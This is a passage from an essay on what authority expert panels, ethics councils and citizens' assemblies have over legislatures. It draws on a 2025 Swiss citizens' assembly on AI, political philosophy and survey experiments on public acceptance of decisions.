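In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI in a citizens' assembly at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. EPFL's AI Center organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, and Demoscan, an association that specialises in such processes, designed the programme. The AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection and the results.

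The organisers sent an invitation and a survey to 7,000 people whom the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random, and 734 answered the survey. Of these, 177 people (2.5 per cent of those invited) were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then used a weighted lottery, which adjusted each volunteer's chance of being selected so that the group would be close to targets for traits such as age, sex, education and political position.

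The lottery corrected some of the imbalance among the volunteers. University-educated people made up 44 per cent of survey respondents, 49 per cent of volunteers and 38 per cent of members. But the organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who knew little about AI, so the survey respondents may already have been unrepresentative. The organisers do not list attitudes to AI among their selection criteria, so the lottery would not have corrected for this.

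The assembly had a very open task: to express its concerns and expectations about AI and turn them into proposals for politicians and society. On the first weekend, members heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second weekend, they reduced these to five issues, drafted proposals in small groups, and settled the final versions by discussion and vote. The organisers edited the text on a large screen in front of everyone, which made it hard to change the meaning unnoticed.

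The assembly made 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. Members wanted a federal office for AI, secure research funding, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and a task force on cybercrime. In their preamble, they asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously. None of the proposals would restrict how powerful AI may become, although 63 per cent of the survey respondents worried about it becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. An assembly with such a broad task may never reach the question a legislature most needs answered.

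A harder problem is that organisers may influence what members conclude. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center helped organise the assembly, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again at the expert hearings. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of where it might go. They may well have reached this view by themselves, because 57 per cent of survey respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, far more than trusted technology companies. Members also rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but they could only judge what they heard and would have had difficulty noticing a missing argument. Having someone outside EPFL choose the speakers would have removed much of the doubt.

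The assembly had no formal link to any parliament. The EPFL AI Center and a foundation paid for it, and the report presents the proposals as a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political debate. The two national politicians spoke at it, but the report mentions no commitment by parliament to debate or respond to the proposals.

### Do members learn and change their minds?

In an exit survey of 39 of the 40 members of the Swiss assembly, members reported on average a more favourable view of AI than before, a statistically significant shift. In Germany, Sack and colleagues interviewed assembly members and gave them questionnaires, the first of which just over 100 answered. Members said that the lectures and discussions had taught them about nutrition policy and made them better at debating it.

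Neither result measures learning very well. People who have given up several weekends have a reason to feel that they learned something, so a test of their knowledge would be more convincing than their own opinion of it. The Swiss members may have become more favourable to AI because they understood it better, or because they had spent four days as guests of an AI research centre. In *Citizens' report on nutrition handed over*, a member of the German advisory board praised the recommendations for reflecting the scientific consensus, but the assembly's members could have either learned the science or followed the experts who advised them.

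The lottery makes a better test possible, because the volunteers who are not drawn can serve as a comparison group. In Switzerland, researchers could have asked the 40 members and the 137 volunteers who missed out the same questions about facts and opinions, before and after the assembly. After adjusting for the weighted draw, any extra change among the members would probably be an effect of taking part. With only 40 members, though, such a study could reliably detect only large changes.

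## What gives unelected advisers a claim on a legislature?

Knowledge alone does not give an advisory body the right to be obeyed, whether its members are Nobel laureates or citizens who learned a great deal by serving on an assembly. How much justification the body needs depends on what it asks for. If it only wants Congress to read its report before voting on the SAFE AI Act, it has to show little more than that the report is competent. It needs a stronger argument to ask legislators to defer to it, and a stronger one still to decide in their place.

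In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) writes that a body would need both authority and legitimacy to make decisions. Authority is the moral power to place people under a duty by commanding them. Legitimacy, as he uses the word, means that the process that produced the commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. Surveys can measure whether people regard a decision as rightful, but not whether they are correct.

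### The case for each kind of adviser

Estlund attacks the case for experts, but he first states it bluntly. In life-and-death medical decisions, he asks, "what could be stupider than holding a vote?" In an earlier essay, he granted that if some people know what a society ought to do, there is a strong reason to give them the power to get it done.

Most voters have little reason to become experts. Christiano (2012), in *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens*, starts from Anthony Downs's argument that a single vote almost never changes an election, so a voter who spent weeks studying trade policy would gain almost nothing from it. Christiano adds that most people have jobs and families, and that specialists are no better off outside their own field. Members of Congress are paid to study policy, but they vote on far too many subjects to master.

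Some critics of democracy, including Pincione and Tesón, claim that voters and politicians ignore even the best available science. They cite minimum wages and trade barriers, which most Americans support although, they say, economists have shown both to be harmful. Christiano replies that economists disagree about both. A legislature that wants to follow the experts therefore has to find out first whether they agree.

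*Should ethicists give advice?*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, points out that ethical questions arise in politicised areas such as medicine, the environment and data protection. A government that consults scientists and lawyers on these has no obvious reason to leave ethicists out. Supporters of an ethics council can add that politicians mostly argue among people who share their assumptions, whereas a theologian on the German council has to give reasons that a utilitarian colleague will take seriously. The council then publishes those reasons for anyone to check.

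Lafont (2017), an opponent of citizens' assemblies, gives one of the clearest statements of the case for them in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, which describes their appeal as a combination of a mirror and a filter. The lottery produces a group that resembles the public, and the hearings replace the group's first impressions with considered judgements. The result is supposed to be what the whole country would think if it had the time. Members also seldom have a hidden interest in the outcome.

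### Being right does not put anyone in charge

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he denies that this entitles them to rule, and calls the inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A surgeon knows more than the patient, but is allowed to operate mainly because the patient has consented. Most people have never consented to their government, let alone to a panel of scientists.

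He illustrates the point with religion. Suppose that one religion is true and its clergy know what God wants the law to be. They would still have no right to govern people who reasonably doubt it, because those people cannot recognise the clergy as experts. Similarly, a company's AI researchers may be right about how dangerous their next model is, but a citizen could reasonably suspect them of bias.

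Estlund asks for a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, rather than to everybody, because requiring everybody's acceptance would give Nazis a veto. He leaves open exactly which views qualify. The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this part of the theory in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). Caplan thought that "because I know best" was a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. The second complaint has some force, because whoever draws up the list of qualified views can decide the argument by including or leaving out those who distrust experts.

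Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority bosses people too, so he has to explain why it may. Fairness alone is not enough, because tossing a coin between two bills would also treat everyone equally, and nobody thinks a coin toss could justify a tax law. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer may not free a convict he privately believes innocent, because the trial, though fallible, was a serious attempt to find the truth. He argues that democratic laws bind in the same way, within limits, because the procedure does better than chance and better than any other procedure acceptable to all qualified views. Experts might do better still, but not everyone has reason to accept them as rulers.

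This argument leaves plenty of room for advice. If laws bind partly because legislatures tend to decide well, a legislature that refuses to look at the evidence weakens its claim to be obeyed. Estlund's objection applies only when an adviser's knowledge is treated as a substitute for the vote.

Other philosophers doubt that suitable experts exist. Peter, in *Political authority and expertise*, argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. *Authority and Expertise* argues that citizens of a diverse society may each have reason to follow different experts, in which case no single expert can claim to direct them all. Both problems affect the clause on AI growth, since experts disagree about how fast AI will progress.

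### Citizens choose the aims, experts advise on the means

Christiano tries to give experts a large role without making them rulers. He argues that citizens remain in control as long as they choose a society's basic aims, the trade-offs between them and the limits on what the state may do in pursuing them. Experts then work out how to achieve those aims and what the other consequences would be. People come to understand their own values and interests well through everyday life, but they can't learn econometrics that way. They also have more to lose from being left out of choosing aims than from being left out of developing scientific theories, because aims reflect the interests of particular groups far more than theories do.

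Legislators would still have to rely on theories they cannot assess. Christiano thinks knowledge can reach them through a chain of people whose expertise overlaps. An economist explains a model to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or a journalist, who explains it to voters. Some detail is lost at each step, but many people along the way know enough to notice a serious mistake. A technical office such as the old Office of Technology Assessment belongs in the middle of this chain. Rival parties also have their own experts, who gain from exposing the other side's errors, and scholars who defend bad work risk their reputations. People who share political aims have a further reason to trust each other's advice.

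In this arrangement, experts exclude theories with no serious support, and lawmakers may legitimately choose among the rest, even without a good reason for preferring one. For example, one member of Congress could expect AI to speed up its own development while another expects progress to slow, but neither could legitimately rely on a theory that almost no specialist accepts.

The filter fails if the experts all depend on the same people. Christiano warns that when one group funds the research, the results are likely to reflect its interests. A few companies hold much of the best evidence on frontier AI, so outside specialists may not be able to expose a mistake. Snježana Prijić-Samaržija raised the further problem that citizens might choose the aims and never learn whether anyone was pursuing them. Christiano (2015) accepted this in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*. He now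 says that citizens need reasonable grounds for confidence, and that rivalry among experts can supply them because somebody will raise the alarm if a party's science becomes seriously deficient.

### Can a panel certify that something is safe enough?

The division of labour works best when a legislature can state its aim and ask advisers how to achieve it. It is harder to apply when the question is whether a technology is safe enough to go ahead.

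Suppose that a company wants to train a more powerful AI model. Let B be the benefit if nothing goes badly wrong, L the loss if the result is a catastrophe, and p the probability of catastrophe. Compared with never training the model, the expected value of going ahead is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when:

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose every scientist on a panel puts p at 1 per cent. If the catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as the benefit is good, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent, and the calculation favours going ahead. If it would be 200 times as bad, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent, and the calculation favours stopping. To choose between 50 and 200, somebody has to weigh earlier cures for some people against deaths among others, and decide how much to count people who are not yet born. So even a panel that agrees on every fact cannot certify from those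 facts alone that the model is "safe enough".

The formula also assumes a moral view, that a government should do whatever has the highest expected value. Someone who believes that no government may expose people to a risk of extinction without their consent would refuse at any value of B. Christiano would call this belief a side constraint, and citizens are entitled to choose their side constraints along with their other aims.

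Waiting can change the answer too. If the loss is 50 times the benefit (B), and a year's delay would halve the risk to 0.5 per cent but reduce the benefit by a tenth, going ahead now is worth 0.49B and waiting is worth about 0.65B. It would be better to wait, even though the model passes the threshold today. Experts can estimate how much a year of research might reduce the risk, but they cannot say on scientific grounds how much a year's delay matters to a patient who needs a treatment now.

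Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that values enter even into accepting a seemingly factual claim, such as the figure of 1 per cent. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge the evidence strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. For example, we demand more proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked the question in those terms.

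One reply, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed, is that scientists do not have to accept or reject anything. They can report that the risk is 1 per cent and let Congress choose the threshold. Rudner argued that reporting a risk of 1 per cent means accepting the hypothesis that the risk is 1 per cent, which brings back the same problem. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that nobody has refuted Jeffrey's reply or a second objection by Isaac Levi, who held that values bear on how to act and not on what to believe.

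Rudner's answer is logically weak, since a panel that is unsure of its figure can give a range. But in practice, scientists must make many choices before they can report any figure. Suppose some of the safety tests on the new model gave ambiguous results. If the panel treats these as warnings, it estimates the risk at 0.7 per cent, and if it discards them, at 0.4 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5 per cent, a choice buried in a technical annex would settle the policy. The panel could report both figures, but 20 such choices would produce more than a million combinations. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that science advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons.

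Dressel reports that many specialists now reject value-free science, some because they think it impossible and others because they think it a bad ideal. Heather Douglas, who wrote *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, thinks it a bad ideal. In her view, scientists may consider the consequences of a mistake when deciding how much evidence to demand, but must never substitute those consequences for evidence. A panel that fears an AI catastrophe may therefore demand strong evidence of safety, but may not treat its fear as evidence of danger.

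Christiano's division therefore still holds as a rule about who makes the final decision. A panel should report its estimate, the range around it and the few choices that would change it most, and elected members should set the threshold. The panel will still make some value judgements, so the legislature has good reason to care who sits on it.

### Is there such a thing as moral expertise?

If the threshold is a moral question, an ethics council's claim to set it depends on whether its members know more about morality than other people do. According to Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, recent writers have given a wide range of answers on whether moral philosophers on ethics committees are moral experts.

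A commentary in Bioethics Today, *A Response to: Bioethics Expertise in the Media of Public Opinion*, argues that a person cannot hold a moral belief just by citing an ethicist, the way they can believe that black holes emit radiation because a physics text says so. It adds that an ethicist cannot take responsibility for what the people they advise do, as a doctor can for treating a patient. Poort and Bovenkerk argue in *Changing expectations of experts* that governments and the public expect the wrong things of ethics committees because they confuse moral expertise with scientific expertise.

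Christiano makes the more limited claim that some people may well be wiser than others about what a society should aim for, and individuals may be able to recognise them, but there is no public standard for identifying them. Any official list would therefore favour some citizens' interests over others'. The President's Council on Bioethics supports this, since its members all heard the same evidence on research cloning and still split. If training in ethics led people to the same conclusions, it would have mattered much less whom the president appointed.

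Defenders of moral expertise can accept much of this. *Moral expertise without moral elitism* presents a bioethicist's skill as continuous with ordinary moral practice, and attributes much of the hostility to moral expertise to a fear of elitism. On this view, ethicists need no special access to moral truth and no right to be obeyed. They might just be better at spotting gaps in arguments. For instance, a legislator may accept fertility clinics discarding surplus embryos but oppose research on them. An ethicist can ask what the difference is. There may be a good answer, and finding it will leave the legislator better prepared to vote.

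On this basis, an ethics council can claim that parliament should hear its reasons, but its vote carries less weight. If 14 members of a 26-member council favour embryo research and 12 oppose it, the result mainly reflects who was on the council. Agreement among members who started with very different views is more informative, because a single shared assumption is less likely to explain it.

A council might try to rely only on reasons that all citizens could accept. Nebojša Zelić took this approach to stem cell research, arguing that everyone wants to improve patients' lives, whereas the belief that an embryo is a person belongs to a particular doctrine. Christiano answered that this disregards one side's loss. Opponents must support a state that in their eyes permits murder if the research goes ahead, and supporters must watch patients suffer because of what they consider a mistake if it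 does not. No neutral principle settles this dispute, so a council that claimed to have found one would be taking a side.

### Does following an assembly mean deferring blindly?

Citizens' assemblies avoid the dispute over moral expertise because nobody claims that their members are experts. Cristina Lafont objects that the rest of the public would have to follow them blindly. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont 2020) says that a person defers blindly when they have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have reached with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly. Someone who knows nothing about poverty relief but follows Oxfam's advice because they share its aims has a reason to expect such a match.

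Suppose an assembly votes 70 to 30 to limit the growth of AI capabilities. Both groups heard the same speakers and read the same papers. An outsider who wonders what they would have concluded if they had taken part finds people on each side who might resemble them.

Lafont argues that an assembly's claims to mirror the public and to filter its opinions undermine each other. If an assembly deserves power because it decides well, it need not be a cross-section of residents. The organisers could invite foreign experts, or exclude biased people, as courts do with juries. But if it deserves power because it resembles the public, the hearings weaken its claim, since by the end its members know and think things that the public does not. Supporters reply that this change is the reason to hold an assembly. That is a good reason to listen to the members, but it does not show that they speak for people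 who never heard the evidence.

Lafont goes too far in saying that outsiders have no more reason to think the majority shares their values than that the minority does. If the assembly mirrors the public, and a person doesn't know how their own values bear on AI, a vote of 70 to 30 means they had roughly a 70 per cent chance of siding with the majority had they taken part. Lafont herself grants that someone who accepts majority rule because it will usually give them their way is not deferring blindly. Her charge of blind deference is stronger for people who know their views are unusual, or whose group was underrepresented in the lottery. Germans on the political right, for example, had less reason than others to trust the nutrition assembly, because few of its members shared their outlook.

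She also has an argument that does not depend on the odds. If people are told only that a well-informed majority favours gene editing of human embryos, they cannot tell whether the majority thinks that the technique is harmless, that its benefits outweigh serious risks, or that an early embryo has no moral claims. Each reason has different implications for what else they should believe. Without knowing the reasons, they can obey the verdict but cannot adopt it as their own view. This matters less when most people already share an aim and need only the means to achieve it.

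### Landemore and representation by lot

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, whose book *Open Democracy* is the subject of a symposium introduced by Mansbridge, argues that people can represent others without being elected. She wants to replace elections at the centre of democracy with a large assembly, chosen by lot, that could deal with any subject. In her view, elections systematically favour some kinds of people in the competition for power, and a lottery would open it to everyone. Citizens could also propose topics and contribute online, and the whole electorate would vote on central issues in referendums.

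She finds a precedent in ancient Athens, where a council of 500 chosen by lot set the agenda for the citizens' meeting. Daniela Cammack, a contributor to the symposium, confirms that Athenians regarded such bodies as acting for the whole city. This helps answer Lafont. A senator acts for people who voted for someone else and may share none of their values, so it seems unfair to demand that an assembly's majority resemble every outsider.

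Landemore continues the case in *Politics without politicians* (2026), where she describes ordinary people governing as temporary stewards of the common good. Greene (2026), in a review of *Lottocracy*, describes Alexander Guerrero's more specific proposal for 20 legislatures, each chosen by lot and responsible for a single issue.

Unlike senators, members of an assembly go home whatever they decided, so voters cannot punish a bad decision by removing them. Ethan Leib asks in the symposium how an assembly that owes the public only an explanation could make up for this. Cammack argues separately that because anyone who wants to vote in an election can do so, it is reasonable to assume that those who stay at home accept a decision by others. That assumption does not hold for a lottery, which turns away people who wanted to take part. The Swiss assembly on AI, for example, turned away 137 willing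 volunteers.

Landemore's referendums would give these people a say. But Lafont points out that voters who had not followed the assembly would decide based on uninformed opinions, and the benefit of the hearings would be lost. There is also little evidence of how a system without elections would work. Joshua Cohen notes that elected institutions authorised all of Landemore's examples, including the assemblies in France and Iceland.

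### Assemblies as a contribution to public debate

Lafont would keep assemblies but use them to start debates that the wider public then settles. A group that has failed to persuade the majority could point to an assembly in which a cross-section of the population came to share its view after hearing the evidence. That would give everyone else a reason to reconsider, though it would not prove the group right.

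André Bächtiger and Saskia Goldberg suggest how an ordinary voter might use an assembly's report, and Lafont finds their advice sensible. Voters who already agree with the recommendation need not examine it closely. Those who are undecided or disagree should look at the arguments, and everyone should if the result is narrow, such as 52 per cent. Lafont opposes voters copying the recommendation without reading it. If 65 per cent of the public would have supported a measure on their own judgement, and copying raises the figure to 80, the losing side faces a majority that looks far more convinced than it is.

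Lafont applies the same reasoning to Philip Pettit's proposal that a commission of experts and citizens oversee criminal sentencing, so that politicians could not exploit public anger after a terrible crime. She replies that European politicians would struggle to bring back the death penalty because most Europeans have firmly rejected it. In her view, an informed public protects better than a commission, because a commission leaves the public as easy to inflame as before.

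The public can take many years to settle its view of a moral question, but the AI models that Congress is debating will be out of date within months. When a legislature cannot wait for the whole country to think a question through, a citizens' assembly's considered view may be the best evidence available of what the country would eventually conclude. The legislature can use that evidence and still take responsibility for the decision.

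### What only a vote can give

A scientific panel can fairly insist that no legislator base a vote on a theory that almost no specialist accepts. A technical office can insist on the same when it reports other people's findings accurately. The legislature owes an ethics council an answer to its arguments, which is more than German law requires, and it owes a citizens' assembly a public debate on what its members concluded and why. It can meet all of these claims and still vote against the advice.

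An election or a referendum gives each adult an equal share in the decision, including those a lottery missed and those no minister would have appointed. Elections also let voters remove people who decided badly. Together, this equal share and power of removal are the best reason people have to obey a law they think is wrong. An unelected body cannot provide them by being better informed.

The power to remove a government protects people less when the government's mistake is permanent. Voters could punish a Congress that allowed an AI catastrophe, but they could not undo it, and people born later would have had no vote. This is a reason to make irreversible decisions harder to take, for example by requiring a larger majority or a second vote after a delay. It gives little reason to hand those decisions to a council, since future generations could not remove its members either.

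## Does the public accept decisions more readily when such a body has advised?

Citizens may refuse to accept a decision that a legislature had every right to make. Politicians sometimes hope that an advisory council will make the losing side more willing to accept a law. Whether it does is a question of perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people regard a decision as rightful.

### How researchers measure acceptance

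Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments. Researchers write several versions of a short scenario about a political decision, give each participant one version at random and ask everyone the same questions. Because of the random assignment, any sizeable difference between the groups' average answers probably comes from the differences between the versions.

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports such an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults. Participants first said whether Ireland should pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, which would replace most other benefits and require higher taxes. They then read that parliament or a referendum had decided the question, in some versions after a citizens' assembly had made a recommendation. The decision always went against the participant's view, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision however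 it was made. Participants then answered three questions about the fairness of the process and two about the decision, such as "How willing are you to accept the decision?" The researchers combined the answers into two scales from 0 to 10.

### Does an assembly help at all?

The Irish participants rated the process about 4.8 out of 10 for fairness when parliament decided alone. Involving an assembly raised that rating by 0.7 points on average, and raised willingness to accept the decision by 0.4 points. These effects are modest, equal to 27 and 14 per cent of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary. A referendum added far more, about 1.5 points for fairness and 1.1 for acceptance, which is unsurprising because far more people can take part in one.

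The benefit was confined to people who distrust politicians. Among participants who rated their trust in politicians at 6 or more out of 10, an assembly made no difference, even when parliament or the voters followed its advice. This is good news for supporters of assemblies, who hope to win over people who are dissatisfied with elections.

Selecting members by lottery may do little to make the public more willing to accept a decision. Jacobs and Kaufmann (2021), in *The right kind of participation?*, found that people saw a process with an assembly as more legitimate than one without citizen participation, but no more legitimate than one with self-selected participants. An open meeting might therefore do as much for perceived legitimacy as an assembly, at a fraction of the cost. However, it would give legislators a less accurate picture of what the public thinks, which is a separate reason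 to use a lottery.

Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, found a similar result in Finland. Their experiment had 2,992 participants and used a real case, a citizens' jury on climate policy that met in 2021. They varied whether participants learned who organised the jury, how it chose its members, whether the members heard experts, and what they recommended. Reading the recommendations and the reasons for them raised trust in the jury. Learning about the jury's design did not raise overall trust, although information about recruitment improved some aspects of trust. Organisers who want the public to trust an assembly should probably shift effort from explaining the lottery to publicising the members' arguments.

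People Powered, a group that promotes citizen participation, summarized 66 studies in *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* and reported "consistent evidence" that merely learning about an assembly increases trust in government. The experiments support a more limited claim, because much depends on what the government does with the advice.

### Is ignoring an assembly worse than never asking?

Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested this with 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Participants read fictional newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three versions, the government asked 50 randomly chosen citizens for advice, then adopted both, one or neither of the two measures they recommended. In the other versions, it decided without them, either after internal discussion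 or after consulting experts and interest groups.

The Flemish researchers used seven-point scales, so the effects are easier to compare with the Irish ones as percentages of the length of each scale:

| Effect compared with no assembly | Ireland (Germann and colleagues) | Flanders (Van Dijk and Lefevere) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice followed: fairness | +9.6 | +10.7 |
| Advice followed: acceptance | +5.8 | +7.5 |
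| Advice rejected: fairness | +4.5 | −10.7 |
| Advice rejected: acceptance | +1.4 (not statistically significant) | −8.8 |

The two experiments had very similar results when the government followed the advice, but different results when it did not. In Flanders, people who read that the government had ignored the citizens were less satisfied than those who read that it had never asked them, and trusted the government less, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. In Ireland, rejecting the advice did no harm, and it made no difference whether parliament or the voters had rejected it.

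The comparison groups may be part of the explanation. The Irish researchers told everyone beforehand that the question could go to an assembly. Participants who then read that parliament had decided alone may have felt that it had bypassed citizens, which would lower the scores they gave and make a rejected assembly look better by comparison. The Flemish articles about ordinary decisions did not mention an assembly. The Flemish government also overruled a group it had convened itself, which readers could easily take as an insult.

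An older laboratory experiment by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, which Van Dijk and Lefevere describe, suggests that people feel more insulted when they are heard and then disregarded than when they are not heard at all. One person divided $20 and always kept $17, leaving $3 for the other participant. Participants who had been able to speak before the division rated that person as less fair than participants who had not.

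If the Flemish figures are right, a government that convenes an assembly is taking a gamble. Let q be the probability that it will adopt both recommendations, and suppose that it otherwise adopts neither. The expected effect on acceptance, in points on the seven-point scale, is:

q × 0.45 − (1 − q) × 0.53

This is positive only when q is above about 54 per cent. Participants who read that the government had adopted one of the two measures were also less supportive than those who read about no assembly, by 0.15 to 0.32 points. Van Dijk and Lefevere had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously, but it matters because governments often adopt only some of an assembly's recommendations.

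A legislature could remove the risk by promising to adopt whatever the assembly recommends, but that would hand the decision to the assembly. It might do better to explain its reasons when it rejects advice. Neither experiment tested whether an explanation would soften the public's reaction.

### Do people mainly want their own way?

The Irish experiment cannot show whether the effect of such advice depends on how much people like the outcome, because the decision went against every participant. In Flanders, participants had ranked eight transport measures before they read the article, so the researchers knew how much each person liked the government's choice. Participants saw the process as fairer when the government followed the citizens' advice and less fair when it ignored the advice, whether or not they liked the outcome. But following the advice had no clear effect on acceptance among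 people who strongly disliked the chosen measures, and ignoring it had no clear effect among those who were happy with them. People apparently noticed how the government had behaved, but this did little to change whether they would accept an outcome that mattered a great deal to them.

In 2022 Luxembourg's government asked a citizens' assembly of 100 people who lived or worked in the country to advise on climate policy, and they made 56 recommendations. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, surveyed 1,777 residents that November, after parliament had debated the assembly's report. They asked about five of the stricter proposals, including higher carbon taxes and fewer livestock. Agreement with a proposal best predicted whether people would accept its implementation. Those who disagreed were more willing to accept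 it the fairer they thought climate assemblies were.

The first result is partly built into the questions, since agreeing with a carbon tax and accepting its introduction are nearly the same thing. The second is more interesting but does not establish a cause, because residents' opinions of assemblies were not randomly assigned. Someone who trusts public institutions in general may both call an assembly fair and accept a tax they dislike. Still, both the survey and the Flemish experiment suggest that the outcome matters most, and that a fair process can win some extra acceptance from people who dislike the outcome.

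An assembly could also increase acceptance by persuading opponents of a decision, who would then no longer be on the losing side. Germann and colleagues found that participants were about equally likely to change their minds about basic income in every version of the story, so the assembly's effect in their experiment does not seem to have come from persuasion.

### Whom do people believe?

In *Building Support for Carbon Tax Policies* (2025), Kristinn Már Ársælsson, John Gastil and Pfeffer tested whether an endorsement changes people's views on a carbon tax. They surveyed more than 6,000 Americans in 2021, 2022 and 2024, asking for their views before and after they read a short text. Some read an endorsement of the tax, which the researchers attributed to a citizens' assembly, the federal government, an environmental group, a consortium of scientists or nobody in particular. Others read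 an unrelated text.

In the first two surveys, the tax would cost an average consumer about $50 a month. Of the participants who learned this without reading an endorsement, about 30 per cent became less supportive. An endorsement reduced that share by about four percentage points and raised the share who became more supportive by seven. In 2022, the standardised effect of an endorsement on average support was 0.16 for scientists, 0.14 for the environmental group, 0.12 for the government and 0.10 for the assembly. The differences among the last three are too small to mean much. In the combined 2022 and 2024 results, scientists were reliably more persuasive than the government or an assembly.

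The 2024 version of the tax would move money from rich households to poor ones. Endorsements pushed some people towards support and others towards opposition, and only those from scientists clearly raised average support. The researchers had expected the assembly to be the most persuasive source, particularly among Republicans, but found little sign of this. They also found no good evidence that scientists were less persuasive among Republicans than among Democrats. A separate 2021 survey of about 1,500 Germans, with no endorsement from scientists, gave results similar to the American ones that year.

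Participants rated scientists as the most credible source and the government as the least, yet the government persuaded as many people as the assembly did. Because the proposal was a tax that would affect their own budgets, people may have paid more attention to the argument than to who was making it.

Himmelroos and colleagues also report that people generally trust experts more than partisan actors, and that 80 per cent of Finns trusted universities in 2024. People tend to rate assemblies above partisan actors too, and in one comparison the paper cites, they rated assemblies about the same as courts. Pfeffer describes an experiment by Fesenfeld and colleagues in which people preferred climate policies from an expert commission to the same kind of policies from a government. In Germany, they also preferred policies from a citizens' assembly to those from a government.

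But advisers who are good at changing minds may not be the best at getting people who remain opposed to accept a decision. The Flemish experiment comes closest to comparing experts with an assembly. A government that followed its citizens' advice still scored higher on fairness and acceptance than one that had consulted experts and interest groups. The comparison is imperfect because participants may have objected to the interest groups rather than the experts. None of these experiments tested an ethics council.

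### From imagined decisions to real ones

Participants in these experiments learned about an assembly because researchers told them about it. Even so, 22 per cent of the Irish participants could not correctly say afterwards whether an assembly had been involved, and 40 per cent could not recall the final decision. The results were similar among those who remembered everything. Outside an experiment, many people never hear that an assembly met, so it cannot affect their view of the decision.

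Some researchers have started to study real assemblies. The University of Turku's *Citizens' Jury Statement Increased Readers' Knowledge of the Issue* describes a 2026 field experiment in which people read a citizens' jury's statement on Finnish forest policy. The experiment shows that a jury can inform people who did not take part, but knowing more about forests does not necessarily make people more willing to accept a forestry law.

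People can also say in a survey that they would accept a decision without having to live with it. Nobody in the Irish experiment had to pay the higher taxes or lose a benefit, and no party leader was telling them that the assembly had been rigged. The researchers asked their questions within minutes, so nobody knows how long the effects last. Nobody tested what happens when a government ignores one assembly after another either. Germann and colleagues think this could cause a backlash, even though a single rejection does not.

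High stakes might weaken the effects further, although the evidence is mixed. In Ireland, an assembly helped about as much whether or not people considered basic income important, and whether their views were strong or weak. But a country can repeal a basic income or a carbon tax. If Congress let companies build more powerful AI on an assembly's advice, someone who believed that the decision could lead to human extinction would have little reason to be consoled by a fair process. The Flemish results on acceptance also suggest this, since following the advice had no clear effect on the people who disliked the outcome most.

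The stories also made it obvious whether the government had followed the advice. Suppose an assembly asked Congress to limit the growth of AI capabilities, and Congress told a regulator to measure and report on that growth. Supporters and opponents of the law would disagree about whether Congress had followed the advice, and many people would probably believe whichever side they already trusted.

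## Should a council speak with one voice or report its disagreements?

It is even harder to tell whether a legislature has followed its advisers when the advisers disagree with each other. A council can avoid this problem by publishing only what all its members accept, but then legislators won't learn what the members disagreed about.

In *How Politics Deals with Expert Dissent* (2010), the sociologists Alexander Bogner and Wolfgang Menz describe how councils differ in whether they seek consensus or report disagreement. Austria's bioethics commission has instructions to seek the broadest possible consensus. The President's Council on Bioethics in the United States had instructions not to make consensus its overriding concern, so it could report a ten-to-seven vote on research cloning without failing at its task. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, makes unanimous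 recommendations as a matter of practice.

A council's rules on dissent affect how its members bargain. If it publishes only unanimous recommendations, its most reluctant member can block any sentence, and the others may settle for vague wording to get that member's agreement. If members can dissent freely, they have less reason to look for a compromise that might have satisfied everyone. Such compromises are possible even on moral questions. For example, two members who disagree about what an embryo is may still agree that nobody should be paid for donating one. Bogner, who studied how members of national ethics councils negotiate, argues that people in a conflict over values have to win their opponents over, because neither bargaining power nor a better argument will defeat them.

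### Germany's decision on stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can probably develop into every type of human tissue, and researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo a few days old. German law banned this but did not mention cells that laboratories abroad had already produced. In 2001 the German Research Foundation, which funds much of the country's science, had to decide on an application to work with imported cells, and two advisory councils considered the question.

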